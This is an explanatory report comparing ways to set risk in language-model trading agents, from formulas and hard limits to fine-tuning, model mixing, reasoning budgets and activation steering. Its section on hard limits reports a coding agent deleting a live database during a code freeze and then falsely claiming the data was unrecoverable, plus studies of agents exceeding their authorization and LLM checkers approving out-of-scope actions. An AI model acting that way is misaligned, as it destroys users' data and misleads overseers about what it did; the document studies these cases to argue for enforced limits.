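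This guarantee is a reason to use a rule, because an operator gets it without running an experiment. But it covers only the order of the settings. Suppose the model gives a company 0.5 on all three of a value investor's scores, and the other terms are close to zero. Then μ is about 0.5, and the trade is 60% of wealth at all five settings, to within 0.03 percentage points. The ordering is still perfect, but changing the risk parameter has no useful effect on the trade.

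### Words, a number in the prompt and a formula

A second experiment by Cao and colleagues separates the effect of using a number from the effect of using a formula. It uses the ten levels and nine actions described above, with a single market scenario. In the first version, the prompt describes the investor in words, from "extremely cautious" to "extremely aggressive", with ten paraphrases per level. In the second, the prompt gives the investor's risk tolerance as a number from 0.0 to 0.9. In the third, the mean-variance formula chooses the action without a language model.

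| How the risk level enters | Rank correlation | Inversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | 0.867 | 33.3% |
| Number in the prompt | 0.956 | 11.1% |
| Parameter in the formula | 0.919 | 0% |

Three of the nine steps went the wrong way with descriptions, even though each level's result averages 500 decisions. One did when the prompt gave a number instead. A numeric prompt may be an easy improvement for an operator who can't build a decision rule. However, the researchers tested the number in only one wording, so it is unknown how much the surrounding text affects the result.

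The number in the prompt also has a higher correlation than the formula, because ties lower the formula's correlation. For ten results without a reversal, the correlation is √(1 − Σ(t³ − t)/990), where t is the number of levels that share an action and the sum runs over the shared actions. No pattern of ties gives 0.919, so the printed figure probably contains a small error. The nearest possible value is 0.921, which requires groups of five, three and two levels. If that is the true value, the formula produced only three different actions from the ten levels, and seven of the nine steps between them had no effect.

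The inversion rate of zero ignores those ties, although the printed definition counts them as inversions. Under that definition, the formula's rate would be at least 55.6% in any scenario with a favourable signal, worse than the rate for written descriptions. An operator who dislikes reversals would still prefer the formula, because a setting that has no effect is usually less harmful than one that has the opposite of the intended effect. Ten distinct levels of risk would require a finer grid.

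The choice of scenario also favoured the formula. Before the test, Cao and colleagues set four criteria for the scenario. One was that a structured rule should be able to distinguish the risk levels, but they did not require the same of the prompts.

The 44% of paraphrase comparisons reported earlier as exceeding the noise threshold come from this experiment's 450 pairs of descriptions of the same level. The median divergence was 0.0335 between paraphrases, below the threshold of 0.0484, and 0.1462 between neighbouring levels. Changing the level therefore usually had a much greater effect than changing the wording, so the descriptions give an operator real but imprecise control. A figure caption in the same paper describes the two effects as comparable, which these medians contradict.

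A text-comparison model measured how similar the 100 descriptions were in meaning. Across the 4,950 pairs, descriptions with more similar meanings tended to produce more similar behaviour. The correlation was 0.614, which is too weak for an operator to tell by reading two prompts whether they will have the same effect.

The formula has its clearest advantage in extreme conditions. In a strongly falling market, the agent with the boldest description increased its position by 96.25 percentage points on average, apparently because the description overrode the market signals. With the mean-variance formula, w* always has the same sign as R, so a bolder setting makes the trade larger but can't turn a sale into a purchase.

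### Errors in the scores

The risk setting γ affects how much a mistaken score R changes the position, because the rule multiplies any error in R by 1/(γσ²). With a variance of 0.04, an error of 0.01 moves the position by 5 percentage points when γ is 5, and by about 18 points when γ is 1.4. A lower γ therefore amplifies the model's misjudgements as well as its good judgements. The variance estimate matters just as much, since halving it doubles the position.

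According to *Grounding Investor Views* (2026), the mean-variance approach often produces unstable and implausible portfolios because it is sensitive to expected returns. One remedy is the Black-Litterman model, which blends an investor's forecast with a baseline derived from the market and gives the forecast more weight when the investor is more confident. Suppose the baseline return is 1% and the language model forecasts 5%. If both are equally uncertain, the blended estimate is 3%. If the forecast has three times the variance of the baseline, it receives a quarter of the weight and the estimate is 2%. The formula then gives a smaller trade when the forecast is less certain, with no change to γ.

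In *Integrating LLM-Generated Views into Mean-Variance Optimization Using the Black-Litterman Model*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models forecast stock returns and measured uncertainty by how much the forecasts varied. The models differed in how optimistic they were and how stable their confidence was, and these differences affected the portfolios. Replacing the model can therefore change the agent's risk even if the risk parameter stays the same. If the new model forecasts 8% where the old one forecast 5%, every position grows by 60%. Variation between forecasts is also an imperfect measure of their reliability, because a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain.

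Wording still affects the agent through the scores. SUM's prompt for noise investors describes the model as an impulsive trader and instructs it to give its gut reaction, with higher scores for more extreme emotion. Toning down that prompt would lower the scores, and therefore reduce the trades, at every setting of γ. A full test of paraphrase invariance would require rewording this prompt and the news as well as the risk profile.

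*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system in which language models write structured reports on companies and the economy, a coordinator uses the reports to set portfolio weights and cash reserves, and fixed rules place the orders. Shorter report formats were easier for the program to read but could change the recommendations. Holding the cash reserve constant, instead of letting the reports influence it, left the estimated return almost the same, so the model's judgement about how much to invest added little in this system.

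The scores may also contain no useful information. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six general-purpose trading agents that read public prices and headlines. The agents bought the stocks with the best news, but their news scores did not predict returns, and they earned as much without headlines. A decision rule that used such scores would still pass every test of ordered response, because those tests vary the risk parameter and do not measure the quality of the scores.

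### Limits that apply to every order

The risk parameter sets the usual size of a trade. An operator can also add hard limits, which are checks in the surrounding program that bound an action whatever the model or the formula produces. In SUM, an investor can spend at most 95% of its cash on a purchase and can't sell more shares than it owns. An investor with 1,000,000 yuan of wealth, half of it in cash, can therefore spend at most 475,000 yuan. The formula gives the bold value investor in the earlier example a trade of 51% of wealth, but this limit would reduce the purchase to 47.5%.

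A cap is a poor substitute for a risk setting because it has no effect on orders below it. If an agent normally trades 2% of the account, a 5% cap affects only abnormally large orders. The operator must also choose the right quantity to limit. An agent with a cap of 5% per order can still invest half of the account by placing ten orders, so a limit on total exposure is safer. A cap on sales could also prevent an agent from leaving a losing position.

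*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* recommends setting cash and exposure limits in the account as well as in the prompt. The account limits bound the loss, and repeating them in the prompt helps the model avoid planning orders that the program will reject. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, found that many trading systems include risk controls in their design but that few experiments isolate their effect.

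Outside trading, hard limits are usually permissions. An agent without a database password cannot log in to delete the data, however it interprets its instructions.

### A prohibition in capital letters

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SaaStr writes that the agent made unauthorised changes during the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

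The warnings were text, and nothing in the system enforced them. According to SaaStr, development work and the live application shared one database, and the agent had direct access to it. After some queries returned no data, the agent ran destructive commands, then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described how to roll a project and its database back to an earlier state, and SaaStr recovered its data.

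Replit responded by changing what the agent could access. According to its current documentation, an agent's sessions connect to a development database, while the published application uses a separate one. An agent that ignores a warning can still destroy test data, but its normal connection doesn't give it access to the customers' records.

This is one incident involving an agent from 2025, described mainly by the affected customer. Later experiments show that written boundaries can work well. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave programming agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that also contained the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code exceeded its task in 17.1% of paired scenarios when the prompt did not state what it was allowed to do, and in none when the prompt did. The reported significance level implies 76 scenarios, 13 of which went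 wrong only without the statement. With no failures in 76 scenarios, the true failure rate could still be almost 4%, which is too high for an action that would destroy a company's records.

The surrounding program also had a large effect. Qu and colleagues found rates of 0.2 to 4.5% for OpenHands, an agent framework that stops to ask before continuing, and 5.4 to 27.7% for three more permissive products. The rate for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product it ran in.

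Agents find it harder to respect boundaries that the user leaves partly unstated. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose an error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there. The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, since every task contains a situation known to lead agents to overstep.

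Overall, agents overstepped at about the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area, but it may still partly reflect which tasks led agents to ask.

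Some products have a second language model check each action before it runs. This checker must interpret text, so it can't guarantee a limit the way withholding a password can. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that checkers approved most out-of-scope actions when they saw only the user's original request, which left out most of the rules that put those actions out of scope. Stating the rules reduced both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, but product checkers still approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions.

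### What a rule leaves out

A formula or permission covers only what its author expressed in a form that a program can check. Replit could separate two databases because a program can check which database a session is connected to. A code freeze was harder, and SaaStr wrote that Replit's architecture could not enforce one and doubted that the new planning-only mode would. Instructions such as "don't embarrass the client" or "be careful with elderly customers" are harder still, because no variable in the program corresponds to them. For these, an operator has to rely on the model's interpretation or on a person who approves the action.

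Fixed scores also discard information. Suppose the news reports that an exchange will suspend trading in a share tomorrow. SUM's model can lower its scores for earnings or asset quality, but it has no score for the need to sell before the suspension. An agent that chose its own orders might respond sensibly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they specified the investor types and utility functions by hand, and that control over a few quantities does not make the investors realistic.

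A rule can also control the wrong quantity precisely. SUM's risk parameter reduces the size of trades, including sales. Suppose two value investors each have half of their wealth in a share with an expected return of −5%. The bold one, with γ at 0.04, sells its whole holding. The cautious one, with γ at 0.12, sells 24% of its wealth and keeps 26% in a share it expects to fall. The cautious investor is therefore more exposed to the share, even though it placed the smaller order, as the test requires.

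The difference between settings can also disappear over several steps. If the expected return is instead +5% and stays there, the cautious investor buys 24% of its wealth in shares on the first day and about as much again on the second. If every order goes through at an unchanged price, the cautious investor then has about 97% of its wealth in the share, and the bold investor has nearly 100%. A test of a single decision can't detect this convergence. A full-year run of the same system, covered later, adds changing prices and accounts. The operator could avoid both problems by having the formula set the holding after the trade instead of the size of the trade. Without short selling, both investors would then sell everything on the bad forecast, and the cautious investor would stop buying at a smaller holding on the good one.

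## Training a model to obey a setting, and changing how it samples

A decision rule needs a formula for the action. When nobody can write one, an operator with access to the model can train the model or change how a program turns the model's probabilities into an action. Adjusting the temperature is the easiest change to try because it needs no training.

### Why temperature does not set risk

Sampling at temperature T takes the odds of one option against another to the power 1/T. An agent that picks the risky option 80% of the time at T = 1 has odds of 4 to 1. At T = 2 the odds fall to √4, or 2 to 1, and the agent picks the risky option 67% of the time. At T = 0.5 they rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. No temperature brings the odds below 1 to 1, so temperature alone can't make this agent favour the safe option. An agent that starts at 20% moves to 33% at T = 2, so the setting that makes the first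 agent take less risk makes this one take more.

The choice model that Wang and colleagues fitted to lottery choices separates the two effects:

log(P(risky)/P(safe)) = β × (U(risky) − U(safe))

If the answer is a single token, temperature divides the left side by T. This is equivalent to replacing β with β/T and doesn't change the utility curve. With β at 1, the square-root agent described earlier chooses a 50% chance of 100 over a sure 36 in 27% of cases. That share rises to 38% at T = 2 and falls to 12% at T = 0.5. If the sure offer is 25, the gamble's certainty equivalent for this agent, it gambles half the time at every temperature. Temperature therefore leaves the certainty equivalent unchanged, whereas a risk setting should change it.

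With more than two options, temperature can change average exposure, but only by spreading probability more evenly across the options or concentrating it on the likeliest ones. Suppose that at T = 1 an agent holds 60% of the time, invests 25% of the account 30% of the time, and invests everything 10% of the time. Its average exposure is 17.5% of the account. At T = 2 the average rises to about 28%, because the agent invests everything almost twice as often. A top-p of 0.85 would remove that option because it is unlikely, regardless of its risk.

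### Training towards a chosen utility curve

To change the preference itself, Wang and colleagues trained their six open models on choices that fit a target curve. They had first measured the untrained models. A program generated lotteries with an expected value between 100 and 1,000 and a 20% to 80% chance of the larger prize. It then paired them into 10,000 questions with equal expected values and 10,000 with different ones. For each family of curves, the researchers estimated the parameters θ by Bayes' rule:

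P(θ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(choiceᵢ | θ)

Here P(θ) is a weak initial assumption, and the product measures how well θ explains the recorded choices.

The curve that predicted 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's new choices came from the Epstein-Zin utility family. The other six families with reported results predicted 55% to 56%, hardly better than a coin toss. Despite these poor results, the Epstein-Zin formula suggests that the model does have an ordinary utility curve. With the fitted parameters, the formula reduces almost exactly to the certainty equivalent under constant relative risk aversion, with r at about 3.5. That certainty equivalent ranks any two lotteries in the same order as the standard utility curve for constant relative risk aversion.

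The scale of the utilities probably explains the gap. At r = 3.5 the utilities of 100 and 200 differ by about three millionths, so at any ordinary β the standard version predicts nearly random choices. Certainty equivalents are in dollars and differ by far more. On this reading the model is quite cautious, since it values an even chance of 100 or 200 at about 124 instead of its expected value of 150.

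The low score of the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is also hard to interpret, because the researchers limited every answer to 50 tokens, which left the model no room to reason.

#### Forty examples in the prompt

Before training any model, Wang and colleagues tried to convey the target curve through examples in the prompt. They gave the model up to 40 randomly chosen lottery questions, each with the choice the target curve produced, and told it to follow the examples' risk attitude. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding more examples did not improve agreement with the target on new questions. The result was the same with other instructions and with the other models.

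The researchers did not test why. One likely reason is that the model had to infer a curve from the examples, apply it to new numbers and reply with a letter, with almost no space for calculation. Many random examples also provide little information about risk attitude, because one lottery is better under almost any attitude. Because the choice model is partly random, some example choices contradicted the target curve. A fairer test of the method would use a current reasoning model with room to calculate and examples close to the point of indifference.

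Prompts still affected these models. On a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 25.6 with neutral prompts, 14.7 with cautious personas and 42.2 with aggressive ones. These prompts changed the model's behaviour substantially, but the examples did not make it match a specified curve.

#### Two training methods

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a question and raises the probability of the answer that the target curve gives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both answers, the preferred y and the rejected ȳ, and compares the model with a frozen copy of its untrained self:

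loss = −log σ(c × [log(p(y)/p(ȳ)) − log(p_ref(y)/p_ref(ȳ))])

Here p is the model's probability, p_ref is the frozen copy's, and c is a scale. If the copy gives the two answers equal probability and the model moves to 80:20, the bracketed term grows from 0 to log 4. With c at 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

Wang and colleagues used six targets. Three were constant relative risk aversion with different values of r, and two were constant absolute risk aversion, in which attitude to a gamble does not depend on wealth. The sixth was prospect theory, which measures gains and losses from a reference point and weights losses more than twice as heavily as gains. The table shows the percentage of new two-option questions on which each model agreed with its target. The last column gives the target curve's own score, which is below 100% because the choices are partly random.

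| Target | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supervised → DPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supervised → DPO | Target curve itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, r = 1 (cautious) | 83.4 → 92.2 | 86.0 → 88.6 | 94.3 |
| Relative, r = 0.71 (slightly cautious) | 83.5 → 92.8 | 88.5 → 94.0 | 96.8 |
| Relative, r = −5 (risk-seeking) | 92.3 → 98.3 | 94.1 → 97.8 | 99.9 |
| Absolute, weak aversion | 73.0 → 92.1 | 94.7 → 96.4 | 98.7 |
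| Absolute, strong aversion | 68.0 → 90.9 | 93.0 → 87.2 | 98.6 |
| Prospect theory | 85.2 → 92.6 | 87.1 → 88.9 | 94.7 |

DPO scored higher in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. Some of its lead may come from a difference in the labels. According to the paper, the supervised labels were drawn from the random choice model, while the DPO label was always the option with the higher utility.

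When choosing among four lotteries instead of two, the DPO-trained Llama agreed with its targets on 73% to 84% of questions and Qwen on 78% to 87%. Guessing would give 25%, and the target curves scored 84% to nearly 100%. The training therefore transferred to the new format, with some loss.

A model could show high agreement with one curve even if it had learned a similar one. An even chance of 100 or 200 is worth 141 when r is 1 and 144 when r is 0.71. Few pairs of lotteries separate those two targets, so a model trained for one would probably score almost as well on the other. When r is −5, the same gamble is worth much more, at 179. The study shows that training can produce a cautious or a bold model, but not how finely training can adjust a model between the two.

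On the 13-question test, the trained Llama scored 24.9 for r = 1, 25.2 for r = 0.71 and 28.9 for r = −5, compared with 25.6 before training. The scores are in the right order, but the boldest target, r = −5, raised the score by only 3.3 points, while the aggressive personas had raised it by 16.5. Training had a precise effect on questions like those in the training data but only a weak effect on others.

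Training Qwen2.5-7B to seek risk made it say it was more likely to do risky activities, but as a side effect it also rated them as less dangerous. An operator who trains a model to trade more boldly could therefore make it worse at judging danger. Wang and colleagues report no tests of whether training damaged the models' other abilities. Each new profile needs its own training run.

### One model for many settings

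Researchers have long tried to avoid that repetition by training a model to respond to the setting. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues put control codes in front of the training texts. These were short labels for properties such as a text's source or subject, and a user could later request a kind of text by its code. SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024) instead put numerical scores for qualities such as helpfulness into the training prompts, so that a user could ask for the scores they wanted. Choosing those scores requires knowing in advance what range is achievable.

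Later methods let the user set a weight for each objective. A separate reward model scores each answer on each objective, and training maximises the weighted sum of the scores. The older approach trains one model per set of weights. The newer approach draws new weights at each training step, writes them into the prompt, and uses them to score the answer.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained Llama-2-7B this way, with prompts that open with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals when asked which ones to hunt for fun. At equal weights it added advice about licences and local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refused to answer. Training took 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 102 hours for eleven separately trained models.

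Under the definitions used here, this is still prompt-based control, because the model has to interpret "80%" as text. But training has rewarded one interpretation, which makes a large difference. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on one pair of objectives, then prompted both it and the original model with a different pair. The trained model's answers covered a range four to five times as wide, so part of what it learned was to act on stated weights in general.

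He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, measured whether each increase in a weight moved behaviour the right way. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of settings in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, and runs from −1 to 1. Their method scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives, while Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 and 0.91. Eleven settings make 55 pairs, so a score of 0.78 means about six pairs of settings were in the wrong order. Separately trained models also scored 1.00, but the researchers trained only five, and a perfect order is much easier to reach with so few.

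Training on a weighted sum of rewards can produce a setting that has very little effect, even though its levels are in the right order. Suppose an agent divides its day between two tasks, and each hour on either task earns one point. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent scores highest by spending the whole day on the first task, and the same is true with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. He and colleagues saw this in a small simulation of a fisherman who can also gather wood, where models trained on the weighted sum mostly settled on one activity. They added a penalty when the mix of rewards differed from the mix of weights, and the fisherman then divided the work roughly as requested. An operator balancing return against safety should expect the same problem with a weighted sum.

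These results hold only within the range used in training. He and colleagues tested unseen weights, but the training set included both extremes, so every new weight lay between familiar ones. Even inside the range, how well the model covers it depends on which weights are sampled most often in training. Of three fixed sampling schemes Lee and colleagues tried, the one that favoured balanced weights worked best for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness and worst for humour against helpfulness. Their method instead keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst.

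The scores also come from reward models, not people. When Lee and colleagues rescored existing answers with reward models not used in training, the results for Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests it had learned the quirks of the original reward models.

### Mixing two models

An operator can also combine existing models. Rewarded Soups (2023) trains one model per objective, then averages their weights in the proportions the user wants. This is parametric control because a program does the averaging and no model reads the proportions. The method relies on the average of two models behaving like a compromise between them, which is not guaranteed. In tests by He and colleagues, it put at most one pair of settings in the wrong order.

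Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, blended the models' probabilities instead. At each token, both a reference model and a tuned version of it compute their probabilities, and the program samples from

p ∝ p_ref^(1−λ) × p_tuned^λ

The formula comes from training on human feedback, where the usual goal is to maximise a reward R minus a penalty of strength k for moving away from the reference model. The ideal solution is p_tuned ∝ p_ref × exp(R/k). Training with penalty strength k/λ instead would give a distribution proportional to p_ref × exp(λR/k). Since exp(R/k) is proportional to p_tuned/p_ref, this is proportional to p_ref × (p_tuned/p_ref)^λ, which is the mixture above. Changing λ therefore imitates retraining with a different penalty.

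Suppose the reference model picks the risky option 50% of the time and a cautiously tuned version picks it 20% of the time. Their odds of picking it are 1 and 0.25, so the mixture's odds are 0.25^λ. At λ = 0.5 the odds are 0.5, and the agent takes the risk 33% of the time. At λ = 2 the odds are 0.0625, and it takes the risk about 6% of the time. Unlike temperature, λ can reverse a preference, because each unit of λ shifts the log odds by a fixed amount instead of rescaling them. For one choice between two tokens, the probability of the risky option always changes monotonically with λ and can be calculated from the two starting probabilities.

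However, the direction in which λ shifts behaviour depends on the tuned model. If tuning had accidentally raised risk-taking in an unusual market from 50% to 60%, setting λ to 2 for extra caution would raise it to 69%. The guarantee also weakens over a long text, because mixing token by token only approximates mixing whole answers.

Liu and colleagues compared mixtures with models that they retrained at each penalty strength. On summaries of Reddit posts, the two performed similarly, even at λ above 1. When rewriting arguments for and against a proposal, Google's PaLM 2 invented content at λ close to 0 and less at 2, but at 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same mixture to image generators and reports the most stable results for λ between 0 and 1.

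Running two models doubles the time and memory needed. The operator also needs both models' probabilities for every token, so the method mainly suits open models. Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixture to find a good strength, then training one model at that strength.

### Setting how long a model reasons

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many let the user adjust how much they write. A program can count the tokens, so researchers can check whether a model followed a requested length far more easily than whether it followed a requested risk profile.

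Simply asking a model to limit its reasoning works poorly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. The model reasoned longer when asked for more, but a fourfold increase in the request lengthened the reasoning by only 70%. Blunter requests can shorten output more. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), the instruction to answer "in minimal tokens" cut length by 38% to 63% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points. *SEER* (2025) found that asking for concise reasoning shortened it only slightly and inconsistently in most models. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which cut its reasoning by more than half on a programming test, possibly because it already supports explicit control of length.

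Training makes the request far more accurate. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added the sentence "Think for n tokens" to mathematics problems and trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with the reward

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

An answer that missed the requested length by 1,000 tokens lost 0.3 points, just under a third of the value of a correct answer. On mathematics, the average length came within about 3% of the request, but individual answers typically missed it by 18%, which longer training reduced to 10%. The average length missed by 21% on other reasoning tasks and by 41% on general knowledge. As in the risk results of Wang and colleagues, control was more precise on the kind of task used in training than on other tasks.

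#### Requests against enforced limits

A program can also end the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and make the model answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) compared this with prompting in seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Some models often used up a limit of 32,000 tokens without producing code. Prompts greatly reduced the problem in some models but not in others, and sometimes lowered accuracy. Enforced limits were more direct and improved results for the models most likely to run out of tokens. In 94% of the failed cases the model was repeating itself, so the limit cut off little of value.

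A token limit that cuts off useful reasoning can lose more money than it saves. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) examined small models bidding in auctions. Four of them lost value mainly because a token limit, which the program applied exactly, stopped them before they had evaluated every option. With a looser limit of 4,096 tokens, they usually stopped on their own after 980 to 1,390 tokens and recovered at least 99% of the loss. The extra reasoning cost about a cent or less per decision, while the best available bid was worth at least $1.75 in every scenario.

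Requests and limits can also work together. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) combined an instruction to be brief with a program that stops the answer once it seems complete. Across three models, the combination shortened answers by 48%, compared with 20% for the program alone. When the researchers removed the program's safeguards, 59% of answers broke off unfinished.

#### Effort settings from the makers

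OpenAI's reasoning-effort setting for GPT-5 had four levels at launch, from minimal to high. An operator cannot see whether a closed service applies such a level as a limit, passes it to the model as text, or does both, so the setting is hard to classify as prompt-based or parametric.

The levels do order reasoning length well. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), average reasoning length never fell as the level rose, in any model tested. But models differ widely in how much they reason. At the level where each used the most tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,076 and GPT-5.2 averaged 7,611. An operator who changes models would need to measure reasoning length at each level again.

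How much the effort setting changes the number of tokens a model produces depends on the task. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that gpt-oss models produced almost the same number of tokens at low and high effort when doing simple arithmetic. They conclude that the setting is an upper limit and that training determines how much of it the model uses. They did not test the limit directly, though, and simple arithmetic may leave nothing more to work out at high effort. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on a much harder logic task, GPT-5.4 went from about 3,600 tokens at low effort to 15,100 at high effort.

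With more effort, accuracy on that task rose from 64.5% to 94%. Agreement between the model's answers to equivalent versions of the same problem fell from 82.5% to 67%, but after correction for chance it rose from 0.05 to 0.21. At low effort, the model had probably given one of the two possible answers most of the time, which made its answers likely to match by chance.

More effort usually improves decisions, with diminishing returns. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), GPT-5 mini played noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. It made the best move 76% of the time at low effort and 92% at high effort, which used five times as many tokens. The evidence that high effort does harm is weaker. In *PerspectiveGap* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 63% of scenarios at medium effort and 53% at both low and high effort, but that is a difference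 of only three of the 30 scenarios.

None of these experiments tested both an effort setting and a request for brevity on the same model, so the comparison is indirect. It suggests that the effort setting is better at putting lengths in the right order, but that neither control has an advantage in reaching an exact length. Effort is also no substitute for a risk setting, because the agents that exceeded their authority in the tests described earlier did so about as often at high effort as at low.

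A number in a request to a commercial service may also have no effect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) sent several models a limit on reasoning tokens through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to different providers. According to the gateway's documentation, Anthropic's models obey the limit, and the gateway converts it to an effort level for OpenAI's models. The documentation does not cover open models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen3, which averaged between 1,074 and 1,617 tokens at every setting, including zero. With the limit at 1,024, R1 exceeded it in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. The researchers therefore analysed the recorded token counts instead of the requested limits.

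## Steering the model's internal activations

Activation steering does not change a model's weights, so an operator can adjust the steering from one request to the next without retraining. Unlike temperature, it acts before the model has finished computing its probabilities.

### Adding a direction

Each layer of a model adds its own contribution to the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model holds at each token. In Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, the list has 3,584 numbers. At a chosen layer, steering replaces the list h with

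h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction (a list of the same length) and α is the steering strength. If h is (2, −1, 4), v is (1, 0, −1) and α is 0.5, then h′ is (2.5, −1, 3.5). The remaining layers compute from h′ as they would have from h. A negative α moves the activations the opposite way, so one direction can serve for both caution and boldness.

Suppose the probability that an agent picks the safe option is

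p = 1/(1 + e^(2−α))

| Strength α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the safe option | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The probability of the safe option rises gradually with α and then levels off. Raising α from 1 to 2 adds 23 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 3. The log odds of the safe option are α − 2, so each unit increase in α shifts them by the same amount, as λ did in the mixture of two models. A real model has many non-linear layers between the steering point and the answer, so this pattern can hold only roughly and over a limited range.

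The curve has no jumps, and neither does a real model's probability as a function of α, because α can take any value and the model's calculations are continuous. Instructions don't have such in-between values. A continuous curve could still be very steep, reverse direction, or level off before it reaches the behaviour the operator wants.

### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest method contrasts examples. Researchers run pairs of texts through the model, such as a bold and a cautious answer to the same question, and average the differences between their activations:

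v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

If two bold texts produce activations of (3, 1) and (5, 2) and their cautious partners produce (1, 1) and (2, 0), the differences are (2, 0) and (3, 2), and v is their average, (2.5, 1). Averaging over many pairs tends to cancel out accidental differences between the texts. Some variants instead use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations, or the differences between them, vary most.

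A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations and estimates the probability that a text is bold:

p(bold) = σ(w · h + b)

Training finds the w and b that best separate the two kinds of example. Because w points in the direction that raises the probe's score fastest, researchers scale it to a length of 1 and use it as v. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about boldness, but not that the model uses it when choosing. Researchers can test that only by adding v to the activations and observing what the model does.

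Both methods need examples of a behaviour that someone chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from ordinary text. It is a small second network with two halves. The encoder turns h into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + k × (number of non-zero entries in z)

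so the network has to describe each hidden state accurately with few active entries. Each entry is called a feature, and the decoder has a direction for each one. Raising a feature by α adds α times its direction to the activations, so that direction can serve as v. Researchers still have to work out what a feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it, and their labels can be loose.

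### A choice between shares and Treasuries

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) compared steering with prompting on Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and US Treasuries, and recorded the probability of each answer. For prompting, they told the model to be 10%, 20%, 30% and so on more risk-averse. For steering, they left the prompt unchanged and raised the feature labelled "avoidance and caution in various contexts", one of 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder.

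Both controls made the model favour Treasuries. The probability changed gradually with steering but jumped with the prompts. The jumps remained when the researchers used smaller steps between −10% and 10%. GPT-5.5, a much larger model, also responded to the prompts in jumps.

Some of the smoothness comes from how Chen and colleagues set the strengths. They first chose a target probability π, then estimated the strength needed to reach it:

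α = (log(π/(1 − π)) − L)/g

where L is the log odds without steering and g is how fast the log odds rise with α at zero. On the curve above, L is −2 and g is 1. A setting of "50%" aims halfway between the starting 12% and certainty, at 56%, which requires an α of 2.24. The scale on the chart therefore already corrects for the levelling off. The prompts had no such correction, since nobody had measured what "20% more risk-averse" does before choosing the wording. Even so, calibration couldn't have removed the jumps, because this family of prompts contained no wording that gave the missing probabilities.

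Steering strengths calibrated on one version of the question produced nearly the same response on two rewordings. This is some evidence that steering has a consistent effect across paraphrases, although the rewordings were close to the original.

The autoencoder also let the researchers see what else the prompts changed. They sorted 7,278 features into 46 economic topics and compared the model's activations with and without an instruction to be 100% more risk-averse. Activations rose most for risk aversion, but they also changed for other topics, such as passive investing and beta (how closely a share follows the market). The largest of these other changes was about half the size of the change for risk aversion.

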